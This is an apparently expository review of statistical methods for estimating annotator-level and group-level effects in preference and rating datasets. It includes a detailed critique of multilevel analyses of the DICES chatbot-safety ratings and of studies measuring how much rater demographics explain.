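# Modeling annotator-level and group-level effects in preference and rating datasets

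## What rater effects and group effects are, and how they are estimated

AI developers train and test systems on labels from people, called raters, who mark comments as hateful, score a chatbot's replies for safety or choose the better of two replies. Raters often disagree about the same item. A rater effect is the part of a label that depends on the individual who gave it. A group effect is the part shared by raters who declare that they belong to the same group, such as an age band or a political party. Researchers estimate both effects with statistical models, then either remove them from the labels or keep them as information about how people judge.

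Suppose five raters read one chatbot reply and score how offensive it is, from 1 to 5. They give 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rater who gave the 5 may score nearly everything high, or she may belong to a group whose members take offence more readily on average. The reply may contain a joke about her religion that bothered her and hardly anyone else on the panel. Or she may have been tired and would give a 3 tomorrow. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using five scores on one item, but they can do so, at least in part, when the same people score many of the same items.

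### The crossed model

The usual model writes each score as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + group + rater within group + rater-item interaction + noise

The item term is the difference between this item and the average item. The group term is a shift common to all members of a group, and the rater term is a person's general leniency or severity beyond that shift. The interaction covers a person's reactions to particular items, such as the joke about religion. Noise is the variation that would appear if the same person scored the same item again. Statisticians call raters and items "crossed" because any rater can score any item. Raters are "nested" in groups because each person belongs to only one age band.

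Each term has a variance, called a variance component. If the terms are independent, these components add up to the total variance of the ratings. The invented figures below are for a 5-point scale and add up to 1.00, so each component is also a share of the total.

| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Group | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Rater within group | 0.16 | 0.40 |
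| Interaction and noise | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Even a group share of 4% can mean a visible gap on a 5-point scale. With two groups of equal size, a variance of 0.04 puts each group 0.2 points from the overall mean (0.2 squared is 0.04), so the groups are 0.4 points apart. Group membership is still a poor predictor of an individual's leniency. If leniency follows a normal distribution within each group, a random member of the higher-scoring group will score lower than a random member of the other group about one time in four.

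Averaging ratings reduces the effects of individual raters but not an effect that all the raters share. When five raters score an item, the variance from individual leniency falls from 0.16 to 0.032, and the variance from interaction and noise falls from 0.35 to 0.07. If all five come from one group, however, that group's 0.2 shift remains in the average. A hundred raters from the group would reduce the random error to about 0.07 points but leave the shift at 0.2, so their average would be more precise but still biased for the population as a whole. Reweighting the groups to their population shares (post-stratification) corrects this, provided that the panel includes members of both groups.

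The equation above gives each group one constant shift, which may be too simple. If two groups agree on most replies but disagree on replies about policing, an analyst adds an item-by-group term. Groups can also differ in how much their members vary in harshness. *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, a study of how people score the quality of reviews of scientific papers, models each score as quality plus evaluator offset plus noise. It estimates a separate offset variance for each type of evaluator, because a paper's authors might vary more in harshness than, for example, the meta-reviewers who oversee its assessment.

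### Fixed and random effects, intercepts and slopes

An analyst has to decide which terms to treat as fixed and which as random. Under the most common convention, a fixed effect is a separate coefficient for each named category, such as each of two age bands. Random effects are draws from a distribution, whose variance the analyst estimates along with the draws. A mixed-effects (or multilevel) model has both. The statistics paper *Analysis of variance* outlines five definitions of the terms, and a factor can be fixed under some and random under others. One definition depends on whether the analyst is interested in these particular categories or in the population they come from, and another on whether the estimate uses shrinkage, which the next part explains. The paper suggests asking how the conclusions change when the analyst switches a set of effects from fixed to random on the same data.

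Conclusions about which models differ can change completely when an analysis treats raters as a sample from a wider population instead of as fixed. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three fluent Bangla speakers score the emoji summaries that eight language models wrote for 290 sentences. A conventional analysis, which in effect treats the three raters as fixed, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample, they tested the differences between models against the raters' disagreement about models, and no pair differed significantly. The first analysis concerns what these three people prefer on average, and the second concerns what another panel would prefer. The second test has little power with only three raters, so the models may still differ, but the result shows that the leaderboard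 was not well supported beyond the panel that produced it.

A rater's general leniency is a random intercept: it moves all of that person's scores up or down by the same amount. Some raters also stretch or compress the scale, which calls for a random slope. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a method for adjusting reward models to individual raters, writes both into one line. (A reward model learns from human judgments to score AI outputs.)

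score = slope × reward-model output + offset + noise

Each rater has a slope and an offset. The slope is the number of points on that rater's scale that correspond to one unit of model reward, and the offset is the score the rater gives to a response with zero reward. Raters seem to differ in both. In the aesthetic judgments of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' mean scores ran from 2.30 to 3.65, and the fraction of extreme scores (1 or 5) ran from 10% to 81%. An offset alone can account for the differences in mean score, but not for a rater's tendency to use both ends of the scale.

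Papers often summarize such models with R-squared, the share of variance explained, but readers need to know which version is meant. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, define marginal R-squared as the share explained by the fixed effects and conditional R-squared as the share explained by the fixed and random effects together. With group as the fixed effect and items and raters as random effects, the example above has a marginal R-squared of 0.04 and a conditional R-squared of 0.65. Reading the second figure as the explanatory power of demographics would overstate it by a factor of sixteen. R-squared is ambiguous here because, as *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* points out, a multilevel model has unexplained variance at every level, and it is not obvious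 which level should count as the residual.

For yes-or-no labels, a logistic mixed model places the rater effects on a hidden continuous scale, and the form of the model determines the noise variance on that scale. Nakagawa and colleagues give two ways to calculate this variance. One gives π²/3, about 3.29, and the other gives at least 4. If there are no other terms, a rater variance of 1.0 is 23% of the total under the first and at most 20% under the second. Two studies can therefore report different rater shares for identical binary data.

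### Partial pooling

If one rater's five scores in the worked example average 1.0 point higher than expected given the items and her group, the naive estimate of her personal offset is 1.0. But an average of only five ratings has an error variance of 0.35/5, or 0.07. Offsets in this population have a standard deviation of 0.4, so a true offset of 1.0 would be very unusual, and some of her apparent leniency is probably random error.

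Partial pooling, or shrinkage, multiplies the raw estimate by a weight. In the notation that Raj takes over from older work on empirical Bayes methods, the weight is

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of true offsets across raters and V is the error variance of this rater's own estimate. Here it is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.07), about 0.70, and the estimate becomes 0.70 points. With a single rating the weight would be 0.31, and with twenty ratings 0.90.

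The formula comes from minimizing expected squared error. If w is the weight, the expected error is (1 − w)²τ² + w²V, where the first term comes from shrinking real differences and the second from noise in the raw average. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight above. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.049, compared with 0.07 for using the raw average unadjusted and 0.16 for ignoring the rater effect.

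The analyst has to estimate τ² from all the raters together. One method subtracts the average error variance from the variance of the raw offsets. In the example, with five ratings per rater, the raw offsets should have a variance of about 0.23, and subtracting the error variance of 0.07 gives the τ² of 0.16. In small datasets the result can be negative, and analysts then set it to zero, which pools every rater completely.

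Partial pooling has worked well on annotation data. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a 2018 comparison by Paun and colleagues in which partial pooling gave the best balance between fitting individual raters and generalizing. It can be less accurate for unusual people with few ratings, and the error depends on the mean toward which the model shrinks their estimates. For example, if a rater has given one rating and differs from the average rater only by her group's shift of 0.2, a model without a group term shrinks her estimate toward the overall mean and, on average, credits her with about 0.07 of that shift. A model with a group term shrinks her estimate toward her group's mean instead.

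### Why offsets cancel in pairwise comparisons

Much of the data behind reward models contains no scores at all. A rater sees two responses, A and B, and picks one. The standard model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores:

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a rater is generous and adds a personal offset b to every score, the difference becomes (score of A + b) − (score of B + b), and b cancels. Cattelan (2012) observes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

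Group offsets cancel in the same way. A rater's age cannot enter the model as a separate term, because it would add the same amount to both sides of the comparison. It can enter only through an interaction with something that differs between the options. Cattelan's running example is a survey in which 303 Vienna economics students compared six foreign universities in pairs. Students with good French leaned toward Paris and students with good Spanish toward Barcelona, so the effects of these language skills do not cancel.

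A rater's slope also affects pairwise choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review models that multiply the score difference by this rater-specific number, which researchers usually interpret as reliability or expertise. If A scores 1.0 higher than B on the shared scale, a rater with a slope of 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time and a rater with a slope of 2 chooses it 88% of the time. A positive slope changes how consistently a rater follows the shared ordering but cannot reverse it.

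A model can represent reversals only if it includes an interaction between the rater and features of the responses. Suppose B is longer than A by one unit, and this rater gives length a personal weight of 1.5. Her difference is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so she picks A only 38% of the time. If a whole group shares this taste for length, the interaction is a group effect, and this is the simplest form a group effect can take in pairwise data. A response's position on the screen is also a feature, so a habit of choosing the first response does not cancel.

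All this assumes that one person judged both responses. Some developers build pairs from separate scores, and then rater offsets can change which response is preferred. Suppose A deserves 3.0 and B deserves 3.3. If A's rater scores 0.4 too high and B's rater scores 0.4 too low, A gets 3.4, B gets 2.9, and the pair wrongly favors A.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the rank correlation between each rater and the panel's consensus ran from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairwise judgments and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. A rater's constant offset cancels in pairwise comparisons, but this cannot explain the difference, because a constant offset doesn't change a rater's ranking. Something else must explain it, perhaps the many ties that a 5-point scale forces. Similarly, correcting each rater's offset and (positive) slope cannot change which of two responses a reward model places first for that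 rater. Raj proves this for his method and concludes that any gain has to appear in measures that depend on the size of the scores.

### What the data must contain

Estimating a rater effect requires rater identifiers, which many published datasets lack. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 review of datasets that keep individual labels. Only a few of those datasets report anything about who the annotators were. Without identifiers, a population split evenly between people who always choose A and people who always choose B looks the same as a population in which everyone chooses by coin toss. Pairwise data can be insufficient even with identifiers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, reports a proof that when raters differ in unobserved ways, finite pairwise data cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

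Raters must also share items, directly or through a chain of other raters. If one rater's scores average 4.0 and another's average 2.0 on separate sets of items, the first rater may be lenient or may have received better items. Some panels shift every rater to the same mean, but MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017) object in *Calibration with confidence* that this treats any real difference between the sets as bias. If the two raters also had a few items in common and the first scored those 0.5 higher on average, the estimated gap in leniency would be 0.5, and the remaining 1.5 would be attributed to the items. MacKay and colleagues represent raters and items as a network and show that, with the average bias set to zero, the additive model has a unique solution only if the network is connected, because each disconnected part has its own zero point.

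Several ratings per rater are necessary because, with one rating each, most of what looks like leniency is noise. Lack of overlap in the items raters score makes this worse. If the rater with the 1.0-point excess had scored five items that nobody else scored, the item variance would add to the error and raise V from 0.07 to 0.16. Partial pooling would then give her own record a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.70.

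Separating interaction from noise requires repeated ratings of the same item by the same person. The worked example has only one score per rater and item, so its figure of 0.35 combines the two. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), where the raters are language models, crosses five factors, including the patient, the model and the prompt template. It has only one observation for each combination, so its highest-order interaction is mixed with residual error, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The distinction matters because stable personal reactions are worth modeling, unlike slips, which are common. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If repeated ratings in the worked example put the noise at 0.20, the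 remaining 0.15 would be stable reactions to particular items, nearly as large as the raters' general leniency.

Repeat ratings are expensive, but they can be partly replaced by having each rater score many items that share a feature. Sadab and Sakhawat never asked anyone to score the same summary twice, but each rater scored each language model on 290 sentences, so they could estimate how raters differed in their preferences for particular models. Differences in preference for any other feature that recurs across items, such as length or topic, can be estimated the same way.

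### Removing the effect or modeling it

Both uses of these estimates have long histories. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for inferring each item's hidden true label together with each rater's error rates, and much work on crowdsourced labels still builds on it. Georg Rasch's 1960 model predicts a test answer from the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty, and later versions add the marker's severity.

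Removing the rater effect treats it as a distortion. With an estimated offset of 0.70, the lenient rater's 4 becomes a 3.3. This can improve accuracy a lot when raters vary widely and each item has few of them. MacKay and colleagues simulated 3,000 objects and 15 assessors on a 100-point scale. With two assessors per object, plain averaging missed the true value by about 10 points on average. Averaging needed more than six assessors to reduce the error to six points, while an additive correction for assessor bias, which the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for crop trials, needed only two or three. The simulation favored the correction somewhat, because the scores followed the additive model and the assessors' biases varied as much as the objects did.

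Explicit modeling keeps the rater and group terms and uses them to predict how a given person or group would judge a new item. Neural versions do this with an annotator embedding, a vector that the network learns for each rater. Someone must then decide which predictions to act on. Liu and colleagues list average utility, a subgroup's utility, personalized utility and a robust aggregate as possible targets. They consider choosing the target the central statistical difficulty, ahead of fitting a richer model.

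A model that leaves out the raters still weights their judgments by default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a single score fitted to pooled comparisons from differing people reflects an aggregation rule that depends on who was sampled and on the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference". In the worked example, a panel with four members from one group and one from the other shifts every average by 0.12 points toward the larger group, though nobody chose that weighting.

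Whether to remove rater and group effects or model them depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, separate tasks where disagreement is noise around one truth, such as detecting a tumor, from tasks where it reflects valid differences in judgment, such as rating jokes. They argue that content moderation can be either kind, because a platform may hold that its policy determines the right answer for every post, or that a post is more dehumanizing the more people find it so. The variance components do not show whether an effect should be removed. For example, a group may score replies 0.2 points more offensive because its members use the top of the scale freely, or because the replies offend them more. The ratings alone can look the same in both cases, but subtracting the 0.2 corrects the scores in the first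 and erases the group's judgment in the second.

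## Chatbot safety ratings: multilevel models of the DICES data

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups of raters. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a public dataset from Google Research and two British universities, has at least 60 ratings for every conversation. The conversations come from a corpus of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each has at most five turns, and raters judge only the chatbot's last reply.

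In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues describe two collections. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each labeled part of a set of 990 conversations. For DICES-350, 123 American raters each labeled all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues planned to have equal numbers of DICES-350 raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

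Each rater answered yes, no or unsure to 16 safety questions per conversation in DICES-350 and 24 in DICES-990. The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single yes makes the overall rating "unsafe", and if there is no yes, a single unsure makes it "unsure". This rule magnifies small differences between raters. Someone who answered yes to 3% of questions at random would mark 39% of conversations unsafe with 16 questions and 52% with 24, so overall ratings from the two collections are not directly comparable.

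Many of the conversations are mild. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can simulate people's answers, reuses DICES-990 and prints an example in which a user says he is fine and the chatbot tells him he doesn't have to talk to it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with one that is not mild, in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% answered "unsafe", compared with 36% of White raters. The 95% interval for this 34-point gap is wide, from about 8 to 61 points, because each group has so few people. This is also a single conversation, chosen as an illustration. To find out whether groups differ in general, Homan and colleagues modeled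 all the conversations together.

### The ordinal model

The combined data have 1,340 conversations, 252 raters and 101,286 overall ratings, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. Raters worked in three phases, the first two covering the same 990 conversations and the third covering the other 350. Homan and colleagues had already excluded 31 raters as unreliable. One warning sign was an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters. A sincere minority view could also produce this pattern, so the team inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone.

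The model puts every rating on a hidden continuous scale of perceived danger. A rater's position on that scale for a given conversation is

η = demographic terms + rater effect + conversation effect

plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, cut the scale into safe, unsure and unsafe, so that

P(safe) = Φ(τ₁ − η)

P(unsafe) = 1 − Φ(τ₂ − η)

and "unsure" takes the remainder. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which makes this an ordinal probit model. The rater and conversation effects are crossed random intercepts. There is no rater-item interaction, a simplification that Homan and colleagues acknowledge.

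Homan and colleagues fit the models with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior distribution for each parameter and update it with the data. They chose weakly informative priors for the thresholds because the three answers are not equally common. For all other parameters, they report a Student's t prior with 3 degrees of freedom, centered on zero, with a scale of 2.5. The largest models took days to run on a single processor.

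They fitted a series of increasingly complex models. The simplest has only the rater and conversation intercepts. The next adds race, gender, age, education and collection phase as separate effects. The "intersectional" model lets race interact with each of the others, so that the gap between men and women, for example, can differ by race. Intersectionality is the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for how social identities can combine to produce disadvantages that none produces alone. A second series uses only the 656 conversations for which an expert had rated the degree of harm from benign to extreme. It replaces phase with this severity label, and some versions also give each rater a random slope for severity.

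Homan and colleagues compared the models mainly by expected log predictive density, which sums the log probability a model would give each rating if it were fitted without that rating. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model | All ratings | Ratings with severity labels |
|---|---|---|
| No demographics | −56,412 | −35,303 |
| Separate demographic effects | −47,374 | −26,554 |
| Separate effects, rater slopes for severity | not fitted | −26,514 |
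| Interactions with race | −47,349 | −26,548 |
| Interactions with race, rater slopes for severity | not fitted | −26,510 |

The jump of 9,000 between the first two rows probably comes from dropped ratings rather than from adding demographics. Forty-four raters did not state their race, and regression software normally drops ratings with a missing predictor. The values in these rows are sums over ratings, so having fewer ratings brings them closer to zero however good the model is. The share of variance explained by the whole model, including random effects, rose only from 0.588 to 0.604.

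Adding the interactions improved the score by 25 on all ratings and by 4 to 6 on those with severity labels. Letting individual raters differ in their sensitivity to severity improved the score by about 38. Homan and colleagues give no standard errors for these differences, and they concede that the intersectional models predict about as well as the simpler ones. They prefer the intersectional models because these show how the predictors interact.

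The test is also poorly suited to detecting group effects. It holds out one rating at a time, so the model can estimate a rater's severity from that person's other ratings, about 400 on average, without using race or age. Holding out all of a rater's ratings would test whether demographics help predict new raters' ratings.

### Race with gender, education and severity

The clearest intersectional effect is between race and gender. The coefficient for being both East Asian and a woman is −0.77, with a 95% credible interval from −1.46 to −0.08, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range, given the model and the priors. For South Asian women the coefficient is +0.45, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.04 and a 94% chance of being positive. These coefficients adjust the separate effects of race and gender, so comparing groups requires adding all three. The table does this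 with the median estimates, for college-educated raters of average age and personal severity who judge a typical conversation from the first phase.

| Raters | Shift from White men on the hidden scale | Chance of answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 9% |
| White women | +0.24 | 13% |
| East Asian men | −0.14 | 7% |
| East Asian women | −0.66 | 2% |
| South Asian men | +0.24 | 13% |
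| South Asian women | +0.93 | 34% |

Homan and colleagues describe East Asian women as 53.5% less likely than White men to rate conversations unsafe. They get this figure by exponentiating the −0.77, which is wrong for two reasons. First, that coefficient is only the interaction, and the full difference from White men is −0.66. Second, exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio in a logistic model, but their model is probit. The second error affects all the "odds ratios" in their tables, but not the signs of the effects or whether an interval includes zero.

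They also conclude that race matters only in combination with other factors, but the results of their simpler model, which has separate effects and no interactions, contradict this. In that model, South Asian raters are 1.12 points higher than White raters on the hidden scale (interval 0.78 to 1.48), Indigenous raters are 0.82 higher (0.21 to 1.44), and East Asian raters are 0.64 lower (−1.01 to −0.27). In a model with interactions, the coefficient for a race describes only the reference case, here college-educated men in the first phase, so a small coefficient doesn't show that the race's average effect is small.

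Age has a separate effect. Among White raters, older raters marked fewer conversations unsafe (linear coefficient −0.43, −0.60 to −0.26). One passage in the 2023 text reverses the direction, but the paper's discussion and plots agree with the coefficient.

Homan and colleagues report a finding they call striking about Indigenous raters with a high school education or less. In the severity model, the interaction between these two traits is 1.14, which would be a large effect, but its interval runs from −0.23 to 2.75. They put the chance that it is positive at 94%. The dataset has only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels, so a few people's habits could produce an estimate this large.

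The severity estimate is more precise because each person rated many conversations at every level of harm, which provides more information about how a rater's answers change with severity than about her overall tendency to answer "unsafe". All groups marked conversations unsafe more often when the expert had rated them more harmful, and the increase was steeper for Indigenous raters by 0.23 (0.03 to 0.43). The probability of an "unsafe" rating rises from 20% on benign conversations to 53% on extreme ones for Indigenous women, but by only 11 points for White women. This threefold contrast overstates the difference in sensitivity, because Indigenous raters start closer to the threshold, where the same shift on the hidden scale changes more answers. On that scale, the severity coefficients imply a rise of about 0.9 for Indigenous raters and 0.6 for White raters. The slope differences for South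 Asian and Latine raters are also positive, but their intervals include zero.

None of these models would reproduce the pattern in the lynching conversation, because they give each group one shift for all conversations, apart from the adjustments for phase or severity. Across the whole dataset, the estimated gap between Black and White raters, with separate effects only, is 0.13 (−0.24 to 0.53). If Black raters object more only to a few specific replies, that difference has little effect on the average. Homan and colleagues mention an item-by-group term for race but don't include it in any model they report.

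### Why ordinary regression gets the uncertainty wrong

Least squares regression assumes that all ratings are independent. In DICES-350, 25 White raters produced 8,750 ratings and 23 Black raters produced 8,050. If a third of all ratings are "unsafe" and all are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates is about 0.7 percentage points. But each person rated all 350 conversations, and a severe rater tends to be severe throughout. Homan and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of rater effects at about 0.81 on the hidden scale. At that value, a rater one standard deviation below average in severity marks 13% of conversations unsafe, and a rater one above marks 54%. This variation between raters raises the standard error to about 5.6 points, nearly eight times as large. Adding more conversations would barely reduce it, because the uncertainty comes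 from having so few raters. This supports their advice that a project on a limited budget should have each person rate fewer items and recruit more raters per item.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) argue against analysis of variance (ANOVA) in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, a workshop version of the study. If an analyst gives every rater a separate fixed coefficient, those coefficients absorb all differences between raters, including those associated with age and race, so the group effect can't be estimated separately. Raters in DICES-990 also saw different conversations, so a rater can look severe because she received worse ones.

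The objection holds for ANOVA with fixed raters, but ANOVA can also treat raters as a random sample, as Sadab and Sakhawat did with their emoji summaries. In DICES-350, where every rater rated every item, an analyst could get reasonable standard errors by testing group differences against the variation between raters within groups. The multilevel model is more useful when the design is unbalanced, as in DICES-990 and the combined data.

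Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, compared the two approaches on a different dataset of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labeled sexist or not by six annotators. They first fitted a "flat" logistic regression on gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, then added random intercepts for the annotator, the language and the tweet within its language. In the flat model, women were more likely than men to label a tweet sexist (p < 0.001), but in the mixed model gender was not significant. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the flat result was misleading.

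The coefficient for women, however, rose from 0.020 in the flat model to 0.055 in the mixed one. The two are on different scales, because the mixed model adds tweet, annotator and language variance of 39.6 to the logistic noise variance of 3.29. Dividing 0.055 by the ratio of the standard deviations, about 3.6, gives roughly 0.015. Both models therefore put the gender difference at about half a percentage point or less, but it was statistically significant only in the flat model. Even that result is odd, because with about 41,500 independent labels the standard error would be at least 0.02, and a coefficient of 0.020 should not be significant. Mohammadi and colleagues weighted each label by the rarity of the annotator's demographic categories and of the answer, and the scaling of those weights may have made the sample look larger than it was.

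Education is a better example of an effect that vanished. Holding a master's degree had a coefficient of −0.506 in the flat model (p < 0.001) and 0.048 in the mixed one. Annotators labeled different tweets, so the effect in the flat model may have come from differences between the tweets each group received. The coefficient for living in Africa went from −0.73 in the flat model to −2.87 in the mixed one (about −0.8 on the flat model's scale) and remained significant. Adding random effects can therefore remove a group difference, leave it in place or only widen its interval.

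The paper's headline claim that demographics account for 8% of the variance in labels is mistaken. The 8% is the fixed logistic noise term (3.29 out of 42.85), which is what remains after subtracting the tweet, annotator and language variances.

### Small cells and many comparisons

Homan and colleagues' model of all ratings has 35 coefficients for interactions of race with gender, age or education. Only one, for East Asian women, has a 95% interval that excludes zero. If no such interactions existed, one or two of the 35 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. In the severity model, 3 of 56 exclude zero, which is also about the number expected by chance. The result for East Asian women appears in both models, but the models share much of their data, so the second result is not a replication.

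Homan and colleagues do not correct for the number of comparisons. Instead, for each effect, they report the probability that it has the estimated sign, that its size exceeds 0.05 and that its size exceeds 0.30, which they call large. They argue that Bayesian estimates handle small groups and unbalanced samples better than conventional tests. A careful reader can see the uncertainty in the wide intervals, but the probabilities can mislead because they partly reflect the prior. The interaction between being South Asian and the second phase has a median of zero, an interval of about ±3.2 and a 39% chance of being large. These values match a t distribution with a scale of 1, which suggests that no ratings informed the estimate and that the 39% came from the prior alone. The match also suggests that the actual prior was narrower than the stated one, whose interval would be about ±8.

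Partial pooling could help with small cells. It would move the estimate for a cell with three raters most of the way toward what race, gender and age predict separately. Some researchers argue that this solves the problem of multiple comparisons. According to *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, a simulation study, that argument requires assumptions that are likely to fail. Homan and colleagues pool only their rater and conversation effects. They do not pool the interactions, since each is a separate coefficient with its own fixed prior.

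### What the racial categories contain

Small numbers also forced Homan and colleagues to combine people who have little in common. "Other" consists of four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who preferred not to state their race and one who chose "Other". The 2023 paper reports a large and robust difference between this group and White raters, although its interval includes zero and the mix of people in the group makes the difference hard to interpret. "Indigenous" covers American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues accept that this hides differences of language, culture and experience. They defend the grouping because it protects the privacy of ten people while including a population that, to their knowledge, no one had studied as a predictor of rating behavior.

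The South Asian category is the most problematic. American racial categories do not fit raters in India, so Homan and colleagues dropped the country variable and added "South Asian" to the race variable. In the 2024 version, they call the result a mixture of race, ethnicity and nationality. They count 5 American and 92 Indian raters as South Asian, though their demographic table lists only 46 South Asians. A difference between South Asian and White raters is therefore largely a difference between people in India and people in the United States. It may partly reflect familiarity with American references. Homan and colleagues suggest in the 2024 version that South Asian women may have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which they differed most from other raters.

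The category also undermines one of the study's largest estimates. The 2023 paper reports that South Asian raters had an 11% chance of calling a first-phase conversation unsafe and a 63% chance for a third-phase one, while the chance for White raters rose only from 7% to 13%. Homan and colleagues assumed that the third phase had more harmful content and took the difference as a sign that raters of color may be more sensitive to it. But the third phase recruited only in the United States, so it included at most five South Asian raters, and the comparison is mainly between them and different people in India. According to the 2024 version, third-phase conversations were also less harmful on average, which contradicts the assumption. When the expert severity labels are used instead of phase to measure harm, the extra sensitivity of South Asian raters falls to 0.09 (−0.04 to 0.22).

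Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic categories as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, and expect finer categories to reveal more. They kept the number of groups low to make recruitment and analysis manageable. *Whose View of Safety?* describes DIVE, a later dataset that extends the approach to AI-generated images. Each of its 1,000 prompts has many ratings from demographically intersectional groups. Finer categories need more people, because splitting the 104 raters of DICES-350 by five racial groups, three age bands and two genders would leave an average of about three per group.

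## How much variation follows the rater, and how many raters are needed to measure it

The personal details that datasets record about raters usually explain little of the variation in ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten sets of subjective ratings, including judgments of toxicity, politeness and irony, and fitted the same mixed model to each:

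rating = overall mean + persona variables + text effect + residual

Hu and Collier use "persona variables" to mean whatever a dataset records about its raters. All ten datasets include basic demographics, three add attitudes, and one of those three also covers behavior, such as media habits. They model the persona variables as fixed effects and give each text a random intercept, so the marginal R-squared is the share of variance that the persona variables explain. They report a share of 1.4% to 10.6%, although their table also has one value of 0.5%. For comparison, the same kinds of variables explained 71.9% of the variance in how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

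| What people judged | Persona variables | Text | Persona share after removing text variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 14.0% |
| Social acceptability, mostly American raters | 9.7% | 33.5% | 14.6% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Social bias | 3.1% | 72.7% | 11.4% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 2.5% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers from 87 countries | 0.5% | 50.8% | 1.0% |
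| Presidential vote | 71.9% | none | 71.9% |

Part of the contrast arises because some comments are more toxic than others, which adds variance that no fact about the raters could explain. In the election survey, everyone answered the same question, so all the variance is between people. For a fairer comparison, the last column divides the persona share by the variance that remains after differences between texts are removed. The shares rise to at most almost 15%, still far below the survey's.

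Like the DICES models, this model also gives each group one constant shift for every text, so it misses group differences that change direction from text to text. Suppose the survey had asked whether a person voted for Obama and whether she voted for Romney. Party would predict both answers very well, but Democrats would mostly say yes to the first question and Republicans to the second, so the two parties would say yes about equally often overall. In a model with one shift per party, both the shift and the marginal R-squared would be near zero. Annotation datasets contain hundreds or thousands of texts, some of which may offend one group and some another, and these opposed reactions end up in the regression's residual. A low R-squared therefore shows that groups differ little in average severity, but they may still judge particular texts very differently.

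Hu and Collier acknowledge that their regression has no interactions among the persona variables, so the effect of gender, for example, cannot depend on age. They also tried a random intercept for each rater but dropped it because the fixed effects barely changed. Without it, the residual includes each rater's individual leniency as well as her reactions to particular texts and her slips. The residual makes up about 25% to 70% of the variance. Hu and Collier suggest that it may reflect unmeasured traits, beliefs and experiences, but some of it must be inconsistency.

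The persona share can also be too high, because a regression with many variables and few raters will match some of the raters' individual quirks by chance. When Hu and Collier drew 600 instances from the toxicity data to test language models, the persona share in the sample was 20%, about double the 10.6% in the full data. Chance matches are one likely reason for the difference.

### Adding the individual rater

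A random intercept for each rater measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between raters, whether or not their causes were recorded. In *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) fitted models with and without this intercept to reactions from 291 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated about 50 Facebook posts by news outlets, from a pool of 2,899. Before rating, everyone completed a survey on demographics, politics, trust in the news, personality and emotional reactivity, which yielded 47 persona variables. The models use ratings of arousal, the intensity of the emotional response, on a scale from 1 to 7.

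The post alone explains 13.1% of the variance in arousal. The 47 survey variables explain another 15.2 percentage points, more than in any of the ten earlier datasets. Replacing them with an intercept for each rater brings the total to 31.7%, so the rater accounts for about 18.6 points. The survey captures about 82% of the raters' general tendencies (15.2 of 18.6 points), or about 78% after a standard correction for fitting 47 variables to 291 people.

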